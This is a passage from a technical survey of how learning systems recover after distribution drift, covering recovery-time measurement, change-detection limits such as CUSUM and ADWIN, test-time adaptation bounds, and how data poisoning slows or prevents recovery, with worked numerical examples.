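| DQN, obstacles start to move | 0.958 | −0.008 | 0.660 | 0.912 | 91.0 |
| PPO, obstacles start to move | 0.734 | +0.004 | 0.292 | 0.404 | 83.6 |
| PPO, action scores rounded | 0.734 | +0.004 | 0.748 | 0.828 | 30.0 |

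The immediate impact looks negligible in every row, even where the success rate later collapsed, because a single new episode can change a 50-episode average by at most 0.02. The largest drop in the full results, −0.020 for DQN after a change of starting position, reaches that limit. The five runs could average −0.020 only if the agent failed the first episode after the change in every run. A better measurement would test a frozen copy of the agent on many episodes of the changed task before any further learning.

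The fixed target can also be higher than an agent's performance before the change. DQN was above 0.90 before the change, but A2C and PPO were not, so they had to exceed their earlier performance to count as recovered. When Wibowo and colleagues rounded the action scores, A2C's mean success rate was 0.813 before the change and 0.820 after it, yet its recovery time was 60 episodes.

The same experiment also shows why it helps to have runs without any shift for comparison. Rounding the scores hurt PPO relative to those runs, even though its mean success rate rose from 0.734 to 0.807 with rounded scores. PPO was still learning when the change came, and it did better still in the runs without a shift.

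Wibowo and colleagues also combine their measures, except the immediate impact, into a single adaptation score between 0 and 1. DQN's adaptation score was higher with moving obstacles (0.837) than with rounded action scores (0.756), even though its mean success rate after the change was lower (0.804 against 0.867) and its recovery took longer (91.0 episodes against 68.2). Its success rate at the end of the window, which carries a lot of weight in the adaptation score, was higher with moving obstacles (0.912 against 0.772).

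### Moving averages make recovery look slower

If accuracy jumps from a to b, an n-step moving average reaches a level c between them only after

n (c − a) / (b − a)

further steps. Suppose accuracy has been 0.40 for at least 100 steps and then jumps to 0.80. A 100-step average needs another 90 steps to reach 0.76, although the learner has already recovered completely. An average over all steps since the drift is worse. If the jump comes 100 steps after the drift, such an average takes another 900 steps to reach 0.76.

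Moving averages also make the fall look later and shallower. Suppose an agent in the grid experiment always succeeded before the change, failed for the next 30 episodes and then always succeeded again. The 50-episode average would never fall below 0.40 and would regain 0.90 only 75 episodes after the change, more than twice the true recovery time.

A shorter window reduces the lag but increases the noise. At a true accuracy of 0.80, the standard error is 0.04 for an average over 100 independent predictions and 0.08 for an average over 25. Experimenters can avoid this trade-off by freezing a copy of the model at each reading and testing it on, say, 1,000 separate clean items from the current distribution. This lowers the standard error to about 0.013 and adds no lag.

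Shaker and Hüllermeier rejected alternating blocks of training and testing because the learner stops adapting during each test block. They preferred to test on each item before training on it. Testing a frozen copy of the learner while the original keeps learning avoids this pause, but it needs extra data that an operator may not have.

They also recommend averaging the accuracy curves of many shuffled runs, which reduces noise without smoothing over time. But the recovery time of an averaged curve differs from the average recovery time. Suppose that each of ten runs jumps from 0.40 to 0.80 accuracy when it recovers. The averaged curve reaches 0.76 once nine runs have recovered. If nine runs recover at step 20 and the tenth never does, the averaged curve still shows recovery at step 20. It is therefore better to find each run's recovery time and then summarise those times.

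### Runs that end before recovery

A censored run ends before the learner has recovered, so we know only a lower limit on its recovery time. Suppose three runs recover after 20, 30 and 40 steps, and two others have still not recovered when the experiment stops at step 100.

The mean of the recovered runs is 30 steps, which is misleading because it leaves out the two worst runs. A learner could improve this mean by never recovering in the runs where it would have been slow. Entering the unrecovered runs as 100 gives a mean of 58, but this figure depends on when the experiment stopped. If the two runs had continued to step 1,000 without recovering, the mean would be 418. The median is 40 in both cases, because three of the five runs recovered by step 40. If more than half the runs are censored, we know only that the median lies beyond the end of the experiment.

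A survival curve shows all of this by plotting, for each step, the share of runs that have not yet recovered. Here it starts at 100%, drops to 80% at step 20, 60% at step 30 and 40% at step 40, and stays there until the data end at step 100. The area under the curve up to that point is 58 steps, the same as the capped mean. The capped mean is therefore the average number of the first 100 steps that pass before recovery, and one can use it to compare learners that had the same time limit.

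Survival curves are most useful when runs end at different times. Suppose one of the two unrecovered runs crashed at step 35. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies the curve at each recovery by the share of runs still under observation that did not recover at that step. At step 40, only two runs are left and one of them recovers, so the curve falls from 60% to 30%. Dropping the crashed run would give 25%, and treating it as unrecovered to the end would give 40%. The estimator assumes that a run's early end is unrelated to how fast it was recovering. If the experimenter stops runs because they seem unlikely to recover, the curve will make recovery look faster than it is.

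A holding period adds some censoring. If the rule requires 30 steps at the new level and a run first reaches that level at step 95 of 100, nobody can tell whether it has recovered. The simplest remedy is to run every test for 130 steps and draw the curve only up to step 100.

Wibowo and colleagues count a run that doesn't recover within the 150-episode window as 150 episodes, and a run that needs no recovery as zero. With five runs, each unrecovered run adds 30 to the mean. PPO's mean of 30.0 with rounded action scores would result from one unrecovered run and four zeros. If that is what happened, no run took close to 30 episodes to recover, because one failed to reach the target and the other four needed no recovery.

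This way of averaging can also produce odd rankings. With moving obstacles, PPO had a shorter mean recovery time than DQN (83.6 episodes against 91.0) but a much lower success rate at the end (0.404 against 0.912). Part of the reason may be that a run counts as zero if its performance never falls below its mean before the shift, so an agent that never found the goal, before or after, would have a recovery time of zero. Wibowo and colleagues do recommend reporting, along with the score, whether each learner recovered. Every table of recovery times should also include the number of censored runs.

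### Detection and repair

Some learners adapt at a constant rate without detecting drift, while others respond only after a drift detector raises an alarm. For the second kind, recovery time is the time from the drift to the alarm plus the time from the alarm to recovery. An operator who wants to shorten it needs to know which part is longer.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, measured detection and recovery times on a stream of tissue images from the Camelyon17 dataset, where drift begins when the images start coming from a different hospital. Their controller estimates the type of drift and chooses a response, such as adapting the model, returning to an earlier version or retraining. It also checks a small random sample of labels to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. If that limit exceeds 20%, the controller passes cases to a human.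 Detection and recovery times are both measured from the onset of drift, so subtracting detection time from recovery time gives the time from the alarm to recovery.

| Method | Steps to alarm | Steps to recovery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only, no response | 22 | 210 | 188 |
| Retraining on a fixed schedule | 35 | 96 | 61 |
| Controller without the error limit | 19 | 98 | 79 |
| Full controller | 20 | 62 | 42 |

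The full controller recovered 148 steps sooner than the system that only raised alarms, and only two of those steps came from earlier detection. A faster detector would have helped little here, since even an instant alarm could save the alarm-only system at most 22 of its 210 steps. Detection times also need to be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a detector that constantly raises alarms has zero delay.

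The alarm-only system recovered even though its model never changed, so the fall in its error rate must have come from the data, perhaps because the stream moved on to an easier hospital. Some of the other methods' recovery may have the same cause. A test of recovery should therefore include a learner that doesn't adapt, and the new distribution should last long enough for adaptive learners to recover on it.

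The full controller's error rate can also recover without any repair to its model. Lamaakal and colleagues calculate this rate only on the cases the controller decides itself, so it can fall as soon as the controller starts passing difficult cases to a human. Labels in this experiment arrived 50 steps late, so for the first 50 of the 62 steps the controller had no labels from after the drift. Any improvement during those steps had to come from handovers, an earlier version of the model or adaptation without labels. Telling these apart would require the share of cases the controller decided itself and the model's error rate on all cases.

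The paper's recovery times are better evidence of how the methods rank than of how many steps each takes to recover, at least until a conflict with its violation counts is resolved. The paper defines recovery time as the number of steps from the onset of drift to the first step with an error rate of at most 20%. In a gradual drift, this can give a recovery time of zero, because the error rate is still low at the onset. The paper also counts every step with an error rate above 20% as a violation. The full controller's recovery time of 62 steps therefore implies at least 62 violations, but the paper's table lists none. The alarm-only system took 210 steps to recover, but the table lists only 46 violations for it. The two columns must use different measurements or different units.

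## How quickly can recovery be guaranteed when feedback is clean?

After a sudden drift, recovery time depends on how much information each new item provides and how quickly the learner forgets old ones. We can calculate recovery time exactly for the restaurant score from the first section.

### The running average

Suppose the average honest rating jumps by one unit and then stays where it is. Let the loss be the absolute error of the score, so that error and tolerance are in the same unit. Each update closes a fraction η of the remaining gap on average, so after n updates the expected error is (1 − η)ⁿ. It is within the tolerance h once

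n ≥ ln h / ln(1 − η)

With η = 0.05 and h = 0.1, the right-hand side is 44.9, so recovery takes 45 steps. Halving η roughly doubles this, to 91 steps. The size of the shift matters much less, since a jump of two units takes only 14 more steps.

A larger η makes recovery faster but leaves more noise in the score. If honest ratings have standard deviation σ, the variance V of the score settles where the noise that fades at each step equals the noise that comes in:

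V = (1 − η)²V + η²σ², which gives V = ησ²/(2 − η)

For σ = 0.5 and normally distributed scatter, the trade-off looks like this.

| Step size η | Steps until the expected error is 0.1 | Standard deviation of the settled score | Later steps with an error above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 | 0.035 | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 45 | 0.080 | 21% |
| 0.2 | 11 | 0.167 | 55% |

The 45 steps therefore apply to the average of many runs. In any single run with η = 0.05, the score is outside the tolerance about a fifth of the time, however long one waits. If the chance of an error above 0.1 must be at most 5%, the best fixed step size is about 0.018, and recovery takes about 220 steps. If the time of the change were known, the learner could discard the old ratings and take a plain average of the new ones, and recovery would take only about 96 steps.

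### How soon can a learner notice the change?

A learner must detect a change before it can start afresh. The evidence each new item provides depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the new and old distributions. D is the average of ln(p_new/p_old) over new items, where p_new and p_old are an item's probabilities under the new and old distributions.

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden found the limit on detection. If a detector raises a false alarm on average once every γ items when nothing has changed, its expected delay after a real change is at least about

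ln γ / D

The formula becomes exact as false alarms become very rare. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains it in terms of evidence. Each item after the change supplies D units on average, and the detector must collect ln γ units before it can stop.

Suppose 80% of diners like a restaurant and the share then falls. The minimum delays, in reports, are as follows.

| New share | Evidence per report, D | One false alarm per 10,000 reports | One per million |
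|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.382 | 24 | 36 |
| 60% | 0.105 | 88 | 132 |
| 75% | 0.0074 | 1,248 | 1,872 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens the detection delay by only 50%, but a 5-point drop takes about fourteen times as long to detect as a 20-point drop.

A simple method called CUSUM comes close to the limit. It adds up ln(p_new/p_old) over the incoming items, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises the alarm when the total reaches ln γ. Lorden proved that CUSUM attains the limit when false alarms are rare, which *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, calls the first optimality result of its kind. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal at any false-alarm rate, as *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) notes.

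Lorden's delay measure takes the worst case over both the time of the change and the data before it. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes a milder measure by Moshe Pollak, which takes the worst time of change but averages over the earlier data. CUSUM's delay is about ln γ / D on both measures.

An operator may prefer to limit the chance of any false alarm during a run of T steps. For this case, *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves that for long runs the guaranteed delay is at least about

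[ln T + ln(1/δ_F) + ln(1 − δ_F − δ_D)] / K

where δ_F is the chance of a false alarm, δ_D is the chance that detection takes longer than guaranteed, and K is the logarithm of the average of p_new/p_old over new items. For a fall from 80% to 60%, K is 0.223. With 10,000 steps, δ_F = 1% and δ_D = 5%, no detector can guarantee an alarm in much less than 62 reports.

These limits don't apply to a running average, because it never raises an alarm. A learner that does detect a change must still estimate the new share. After an alarm at the 88th report, a learner that starts from nothing needs another 369 reports to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. It would need fewer if it kept the reports that came between the change and the alarm.

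### Windows that shrink when the data change

CUSUM also needs to know both distributions in advance. ADWIN, a widely used method for data streams, does not. It predicts with the average of a window of recent items. After each new item, it tries every way of splitting the window into an older part of n₁ items and a newer part of n₂. If the two averages differ by at least

√(ln(1/δ)/(2n₁)) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n₂))

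it drops the older part. Here δ sets how readily it reacts to chance differences.

Suppose the share of satisfied diners falls from 80% to 60% after 5,000 reports, in a run of T = 10,000 reports, and δ is 1/T³. Ignoring random scatter, ADWIN drops the old reports after about 636 new ones. Until then its estimate falls only from 80% to 77.7%, and then it drops to about 60% in a single step. A CUSUM detector that knows the distributions could react after about 170 reports with equally rare false alarms, so not knowing them adds a long delay here.

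Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved how accurate ADWIN is at each point after a change. They also found that the original analysis was incomplete, because it treated the window length as fixed in advance, whereas it depends on the data. With δ = 1/T³ and probability at least 1 − 2/T, the old items left in the window c steps after a change bias the average by less than

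4√(3 ln T/(c − 2))

This holds for changes of any size, because a change too small for the test to detect also does little harm. For a fixed tolerance h, the recovery time is at most on the order of ln T/h². The constants are large, though. In a run of a million steps, the formula guarantees a bias below 0.1 only after about 66,000 steps. For a run of 10,000 steps, the formula gives about 44,000 steps, which is longer than the run itself, so the guarantee is not useful.

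ADWIN's total error over a run of T steps with M sudden changes is at most on the order of √(MT), up to logarithmic factors. Komiyama and colleagues argue that no method can improve on this rate.

If the average instead drifts by up to b at every step, a window of N items lags it by about bN and has random error of about 1/√N. These two errors balance when N is about b^(−2/3), which leaves an error of about b^(1/3). For example, a drift of one millionth per step calls for a window of about 10,000 items and leaves an error of about 0.01. While that drift continues, no window can meet a tolerance far below 0.01. Komiyama and colleagues prove that ADWIN's average error is of order b^(1/3), again up to logarithmic factors.

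*A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Huang and Wang, 2023) extended the idea from averages to other kinds of model. The method fits a model to each possible window and picks the longest window whose model does not do significantly worse on recent data than the models from shorter windows. In a nurse staffing test based on records of emergency visits in New York, using data from more than six months earlier cost twice as much as using only the previous week. Adaptive windows cut costs by 3% to 64% compared with the alternatives.

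In bandit problems, a learner can also miss a change in an arm that it has stopped picking. According to Komiyama and colleagues, nearly all bandit algorithms for changing conditions are therefore built to try every arm about √T times, which causes far more regret than necessary when nothing changes. Their algorithm avoids this, but its guarantee under drift assumes that the arms change together, so a change shows up in the arms it does pick.

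### What regret says about recovery

Huang and Wang measure performance by dynamic regret, which is excess loss summed over all rounds. Let R be this total, and suppose excess loss is never negative. Each round with an excess loss above a tolerance h adds more than h to R, so there are at most R/h such rounds. With R = 50 and h = 0.1, the learner exceeds the tolerance in at most 500 rounds.

These could be the first 500 rounds after the shift, or every twentieth round of a 10,000-round run. In the second case, the learner is within tolerance in most rounds but never recovers permanently. The calculation also fails for regret against a fixed comparator, because negative terms can cancel large positive ones, as with the two restaurant scores in the first section.

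Some algorithms limit regret on every interval, which is more informative than a limit on total regret alone. Suppose regret on any interval of length L is at most c√L, and the distribution stays fixed after the shift. If each of the first L rounds after the shift had an excess loss above the tolerance h, their total regret would exceed hL. This requires hL < c√L, or L < (c/h)². At least one of the first (c/h)² rounds after the shift is therefore within tolerance. With c = 1 and h = 0.1, this happens within 100 rounds.

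This bounds the time to the first crossing but does not guarantee lasting recovery. Excess loss can rise above h again at any later time, though never for 100 steps in a row. It can exceed h on at most 1,000 of the first 10,000 steps after the shift and at most 10,000 of the first million, so relapses must become rarer.

### Recovery without labels

Zhou and colleagues also proved upper and lower bounds on recovery complexity for the label-free setting of the previous section, which is called test-time adaptation. The learner minimises a training signal that it can calculate itself, such as how uncertain its predictions are. The bounds depend on how well the training signal agrees with the true loss:

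(gradient of signal) · (gradient of true loss) ≥ α‖gradient of true loss‖² − ζ

When α is large, a step that improves the signal also tends to reduce the true loss. The term ζ allows for systematic error in the signal.

The amount of data per update matters too. Consecutive inputs often resemble each other, like frames of a video, so a batch of B inputs is worth only B/C independent ones, where

C = 1 + 4√r/(1 − √r)

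and r is the factor by which the limit on the dependence between inputs shrinks with each step of distance. With r = 0.25, C is 5, and a batch of 100 counts as 20.

For any algorithm that learns only from noisy gradients of the signal, the lower bound on recovery time is of the order of

C / [Bα(√(ζ + 2αh) + √ζ)²]

Zhou and colleagues prove the bound by constructing two possible worlds whose best models are so far apart that no model is within tolerance in both. The learner has to collect enough gradients to tell which world it is in. When ζ = 0, the bound is proportional to C/(Bα²h).

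Plain gradient descent with a suitable step size nearly achieves this. Its recovery time is at most of the order of

[C/(Bα²h)] · ln((Δ + h)/h)

where Δ measures the size of the shift. Halving the batch or the tolerance roughly doubles the time and halving α roughly quadruples it, while the size of the shift enters only through the logarithm, as it does for the running average.

The two bounds match only if the permitted chance of failure, δ, is held fixed. In the proofs, the upper bound grows at least as fast as 1/δ, whereas the lower bound is proportional to (1 − 2δ)². Reducing δ from 5% to 1% makes the upper bound more than five times as large but raises the lower bound by only 19%. The bounds therefore leave open how much a stricter reliability requirement slows recovery.

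The upper bound also requires ζ/(αμ) ≤ hδ/2, where μ measures the curvature of the losses. Zhou and colleagues write that no algorithm can guarantee recovery when this condition fails, but they do not prove it. Their reference model minimises the training signal, so under their assumptions gradient descent with small enough steps will approach it even if the signal is badly misaligned.

Misalignment makes recovery impossible when the reference is the model with the lowest true loss. Suppose the true loss is ½(θ − m)² and the signal's gradient is 0.2(θ − m) + b. The gradient is 0.2θ + 0.1 both when m = 0 and b = 0.1 and when m = −1 and b = −0.1. The learner can't distinguish these cases, but the best model is θ = 0 in the first and θ = −1 in the second. Whichever model it chooses, its excess loss is at least 0.125 in one of them, so no amount of data can guarantee recovery to a smaller tolerance.

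### Testing the recovery bounds

Zhou and colleagues first tested the bounds using a single parameter whose best value jumped from 0 to 3, with a tolerance of 1 on excess loss. The recovery times below are averages over 100 runs.

| Batch size B | Alignment α | Lower bound | Measured recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.05 | 59.0 | 322 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 15.6 | 77 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 19 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4 |
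| 1 | 0.2 | 65.2 | 323.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 16.3 | 82 |
| 64 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 6 |

The measured times closely follow the predicted 1/(Bα²) and are about five times the lower bound. This agreement probably comes partly from the choice of step size. With a fixed step size, the initial gap would close at a rate proportional to α and independent of B, so the experiment seems to have used larger steps for larger batches and better alignment, as in the theorem. The paper also lists values for the upper bound, but these omit constants, and some measured times slightly exceed them.

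The tests on real images measured accuracy, not recovery time. They used Tent, a method that adjusts a model to make its predictions more confident, on three standard image sets with 15 kinds of corruption each, such as blur and noise. Tent improved accuracy on every kind, by 14 to 23 points on average. Across the three sets, the largest gain came with the weakest alignment (0.066) and the smallest with the strongest (0.705), although Zhou and colleagues associate stronger alignment with larger gains.

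The association was much clearer within a single dataset, ImageNet-C, where the images were reordered to vary how similar neighbouring ones were.

| Correlation between neighbours | Measured alignment | Change in accuracy (points) | Corruptions on which Tent helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.171 | +14.66 | 15 of 15 |
| Weak | 0.157 | +13.65 | 15 of 15 |
| Moderate | 0.090 | +3.61 | 12 of 15 |
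| Strong | −0.028 | −12.65 | 0 of 15 |

When correlation was strong, the signal pointed in the wrong direction, and adapting made the model worse. In the theory, correlation only reduces the effective batch size, which slows recovery. These results suggest that it can also misalign the signal, in which case waiting longer doesn't help.

### Streams with several shifts

If a stream of T steps has S shifts and the learner recovers within τ steps on each of the S + 1 segments, the expected share of steps outside the tolerance is at most

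δ + (S + 1)τ/T

With S shifts, recovery takes up at most (S + 1)τ steps in total. This includes the initial segment, because the model may not suit the stream at the start. On every other step, the chance of being outside the tolerance is at most δ. With nine shifts, 100-step recovery, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the expected share of steps outside the tolerance is at most 0.05 + 1,000/10,000, or 15%.

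The 15% is an average over runs. A single run could spend 30% of its steps outside the tolerance, although at most half of runs can do so. If the largest possible excess loss is 1 and the tolerance is 0.02, the average excess loss is at most 0.02 + 0.15, or 0.17. With 99 shifts instead of nine, the recovery periods could fill the whole stream, so the bound would no longer limit the share of steps spent outside the tolerance.

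Zhou and colleagues' theorem assumes that the learner recovers on every segment of the actual stream and does not derive this from the earlier bounds. For gradual drift, it approximates the stream by pieces with constant distributions, and the tolerance must exceed the error from this approximation. The conditions are so strict that a single sudden shift can raise excess loss by less than the tolerance, so the theorem is more relevant to drift that accumulates over many steps. If the distribution is constant between nine sudden shifts, no approximation is needed and the count above gives the 15% directly.

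### When old conditions return

So far the learner has treated every change as new, but if conditions recur, it can reuse what it learned before. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, studied a learner that tracks an average which changes S times over T steps but takes only M different values. If the learner starts afresh after each change, its total error is of the order of σ√(ST), even if it knows when the changes happen. If it also knows which old value has returned, it can pool all the data for that value, which reduces the total to the order of σ√(MT). With a million steps, σ = 1, 1,000 changes and four values, these totals are about 31,600 and 2,000, ignoring constants.

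Their algorithm gets close to the lower figure without being given either. It starts a new block of data whenever a change detector raises an alarm, compares the current block's average with those of the stored blocks, and pools the ones that match. The total error is then of the order of σ√(MT), up to logarithmic factors, provided there are no more than about √T changes, or one per thousand steps when T is a million. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can reach this rate if changes are much more frequent, because each change takes time to detect.

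Gafni and colleagues bound the total error, not the recovery time, but the restaurant example shows how reusing earlier reports can shorten recovery after a change. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes about 88 reports, and learning the new share from scratch to within 5 points takes 369. If 60% is the usual winter level and the site has plenty of reports from earlier winters, it mainly has to recognise that winter is back. Reuse cannot remove the detection delay, though, or help with conditions the learner has never met.

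Reusing blocks can compound errors, because items that arrive between a change and its alarm are stored in the wrong block. A small error does little harm once, but it recurs every time the learner reuses the block. In a constructed example, unlimited reuse led to a total error of at least order T^(5/8), up to a logarithmic factor, instead of √T. The algorithm therefore caps each block's cumulative influence and retires the block when it reaches the cap. By then, newer blocks from the same conditions can replace it.

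In simulations with four values, total error grew as T^0.54 with the algorithm, compared with T^0.49 with perfect reuse and T^0.73 without reuse. The algorithm also beat three alternatives, including a running average, on recordings from an electronic nose exposed to three concentrations of a chemical. However, the experimenters had ordered the exposures so that conditions recurred. More reuse always helped when the stored data were clean. When the data were contaminated, error first fell and then rose as the cap was raised, and the best cap was lower for more contaminated data.

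## How does poisoning change the time needed to recover?

Steady poisoning leaves a permanent error in a running average, and if that error is larger than the tolerance, the learner never recovers. Suppose the true value jumps from 0 to 1, and from that moment an attacker replaces a random share ε of the observations with −1. The average observation is then

(1 − ε) · 1 + ε · (−1) = 1 − 2ε

so the score climbs towards 1 − 2ε instead of 1. With step size η, the expected score after n updates is off by

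2ε + (1 − 2ε)(1 − η)ⁿ

The second term fades but the first stays. The error is within a tolerance h once

n ≥ ln((1 − 2ε)/(h − 2ε)) / −ln(1 − η)

At ε = 0 this is the formula for clean feedback. With η = 0.05 it gives the following recovery times, in steps. These times and the calculations below for averages and medians are worked examples, not measurements.

| Tolerance h | ε = 0 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 4.9% | 5% |
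|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 68 | 89 | never | never | never |
| 0.1 | 45 | 49 | 55 | 75 | 120 | never |
| 0.2 | 32 | 34 | 35 | 40 | 43 | 43 |

The permanent error rises linearly with the poisoning rate, from 0.08 at 4% to 0.098 at 4.9% and 0.1 at 5%. Over the same range, with a tolerance of h = 0.1, recovery time goes from 75 steps to infinity. The critical rate is h/2, so it depends on the tolerance as much as on the learner. At h = 0.2, 5% poisoning delays recovery by 11 steps, but at h = 0.1 it prevents recovery. Recovery times under poisoning therefore need to be reported at several tolerances.

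These times describe the average over many runs. In a single run with η = 0.05, each fake changes an error of e to 0.95e + 0.1, so every fake pushes a nearly recovered score outside a tolerance of 0.1, at least briefly. At 4% poisoning, the settled score is outside that tolerance roughly 30% of the time, even if the honest observations have no scatter.

### Why a different step size does not help

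The step size does not appear in the critical rate. A larger η brings the score to 1 − 2ε sooner, but no closer to 1. Changing the step size during the run does not help either, as Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved for learners that balance each new task against the previous model. Their proof uses a learner with a single number. If the attacker shifts the average observation by s, the expected error after T updates is

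s + (initial error − s) · (1 − η₁)(1 − η₂) ⋯ (1 − η_T)

If the product tends to zero, the error tends to s, which is −2ε in the example above. Otherwise, part of the initial error remains forever, even without an attack. A learner has to forget its old value to recover from drift, but this forgetting also lets the attacker shift its estimate.

Fake observations that average out to the honest value do less harm. According to Hu and Duan's analysis, a learner can still converge when such noise affects a fixed share of the tasks, as long as the variance of the noise stays bounded. Convergence fails if the variance grows in proportion to the length of the run. Bounded noise can still slow recovery. For example, if an attacker adds independent noise with the same variance as the honest scatter to every observation, the plain average from the previous section needs about 192 new observations instead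 of 96.

A defence can lower the critical rate. Bose and colleagues describe a running average with a penalty that pulls the score towards zero. With a penalty of weight 0.1, the score settles at (1 − 2ε)/1.1 after a jump from 0 to 1. Each fake has slightly less effect, but the penalty alone leaves an error of 0.091. With h = 0.1, the critical rate therefore falls from 5% to 0.5%. Bose and colleagues' certificate limits the learner's average loss in the long run, so it covers the permanent error but not the time the learner takes to reach it.

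A similar term appears in a result on bandits. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (2022) assumes that a share ε of the rewards comes from an arbitrary distribution. In its lower bound on regret, the usual gap Δ between two arms becomes

Δ(1 − ε) − 2εσ

where σ measures the scatter of the rewards. With a gap of 0.2 and σ = 0.4, this is 0.15 at 5% poisoning and zero at 20%. As with h − 2ε, poisoning uses up a margin, and the problem becomes much harder as the margin approaches zero.

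Margiotta and colleagues found a threshold of this kind in accuracy. Their model penalizes the attacker for altering labels, and the attack strength s is the inverse of that penalty. A linear learner with very large batches settles at a fraction s/(1 + s) of the way from the true model to the attacker's target. This fraction rises smoothly, from 0.47 at s = 0.9 to 0.52 at s = 1.1. But if the target gives the opposite answer to every question, accuracy drops from 100% to 0 as the learner passes the midpoint at s = 1. Learners with smaller batches are more vulnerable to a greedy attacker. With one item per batch, by their formula, the average learner reaches the midpoint at s = 1/3, although random fluctuations make the fall in accuracy gradual.

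### Longer windows resist more and follow later

The median of a window of recent observations tolerates a much larger poisoned share than the running average. For example, suppose a window holds 100 observations, all 0, when the true value jumps to 1. If the two middle values differ, the lower one counts as the median. With clean feedback, the median switches from 0 to 1 at step 51, when ones fill more than half of the window.

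Now suppose the attacker replaces 20% of the new observations with 0, to make it look as if nothing had changed. After n steps the window contains about 0.8n ones. These form a majority at step 63, and from then on the median is exactly right. The same attack would leave a running average with a permanent error of 0.2.

At 40% poisoning, the median switches at step 84. At 50%, the ones no longer reach a majority on average. Near 50%, the switch is unreliable because the number of fakes varies. At 45%, for example, a full window has no majority of ones about 18% of the time, and the median then falls back to 0.

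The median is vulnerable to a burst of fake values. If the true value stays at 0 and an attacker sends 51 ones in a row, the median switches to 1 just as it would after a real change. A longer window withstands a longer burst but responds more slowly to real drift.

| Window length | Longest burst withstood | Steps to follow a real change | The same, with 20% of new items imitating the old state |
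|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| 100 | 50 | 51 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 501 | 626 |

On clean feedback, the number of steps needed to follow a real change is always one more than the longest burst the window withstands, so the operator cannot make the window withstand longer bursts without also making it slower to follow real changes.

Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, proved a related trade-off for a method that looks back over a complete record of n observations. It compares robust averages of two neighbouring windows, each of length w. To locate the changes reliably, it needs jumps larger than a constant times

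σ · √max(ε, ln n / w)

where σ is the standard deviation of the honest data. It also needs w to be less than an eighth of the distance between changes, so two neighbouring windows never contain more than one change.

Lengthening the window reduces only the second term in the maximum. With 10,000 observations and 5% poisoning, the two terms are equal at w = 184, ignoring constants. Windows longer than this don't improve the guarantee, and windows of 184 already require changes to be about 1,500 observations apart. With 1% poisoning, the method could detect jumps less than half as large, but only with windows of about 920 and changes about 7,400 apart. Li and Yu also show that no method can reliably locate the changes if the jumps are below the order of σ√ε, however far apart the changes are.

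### A forged change and a real one

The conflict between robustness and recovery applies to every learner, not only to averages and medians. The restaurant ratings that all turned to 0 in the first section showed that a forged change can look exactly like a real one. Suppose that in one world the true value stays at 0 while an attacker changes C observations in a row to 1, and in another the true value really moves to 1. The observations are the same in both worlds during those C rounds, so the learner must make the same predictions, or draw them from the same distribution if it randomises.

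A prediction θ has an error of |θ| in the world with the forgeries and |1 − θ| in the world with the real change. These two errors add up to at least 1 for any θ. Over 20 rounds they add up to at least 20, so the learner has a total error of at least 10 in one of the worlds.

The same proof works for other losses. If the excess losses in the two worlds sum to at least Δ in each round, they total at least CΔ over C rounds, so the learner's excess loss is at least CΔ/2 in one of the worlds. For the loss ½(θ − μ)² used earlier, Δ is 0.25, so the excess loss over 20 rounds is at least 2.5 in one of the worlds. This agrees with the order-C lower bound for bandits, which Gupta and colleagues state with C counted in corrupted rounds.

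The argument also limits recovery time. The running average with η = 0.05 comes within 0.1 of a new value after 45 clean rounds, so it also comes within 0.1 of a forged value after 45 forged rounds. In a burst of 60 forged rounds, its error is at least 0.9 from round 45 to round 60. A learner that keeps its error below 0.9 throughout every such burst needs more than 60 rounds to come within 0.1 of the new value after a real change that looks the same.

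Such bursts can occur even when the poisoned share of the whole run is capped. Hu and Duan trace their impossibility result to the same ambiguity, which is that a learner cannot statistically distinguish widespread, consistent poisoning from a legitimate change of task.

### When the attacker cannot send bursts

Long bursts of fake items are very unlikely if the attacker can forge each item only with a fixed probability, independently of the rest. If that probability is 5%, the chance that ten given items are all fake is about one in ten trillion. A learner designed to use this fact can follow a large change quickly, but small changes may remain undetectable.

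Suppose 80% of diners like a restaurant and an attacker replaces a random 5% of the reports with complaints. The reports then show 76% satisfied. Later the true share falls to 75%, and the attacker switches to fake reports that are 95% favourable. The reports still show 76% satisfied, because 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.76. The reports are statistically the same before and after the fall, so no method can ever detect the fall from them.

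Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, worked out how the delay depends on the size of the jump when each item is fake with probability at most ε. Suppose one knows only that the honest data have a standard deviation of at most φ. If the jump is no larger than

φ · √(ε/2)

then every detector with a limited chance of a false alarm can miss the change for ever. For a false-alarm chance of 1%, there are data on which the detector never raises an alarm with a probability of at least 99%. At 5% poisoning, this applies to jumps of up to 0.16φ, and at 1% to jumps of up to 0.07φ. The limits are lower if extreme honest values are known to be rare.

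When the jump is above this threshold but below about one standard deviation, the delay is on the order of ln(t₀/α)/jump², where t₀ is the time of the change and α is the permitted chance of a false alarm. Poisoning does not change this rate, so detection can work about as well as on clean data until it fails altogether. The change must also come late enough for the detector to have learned what normal data look like.

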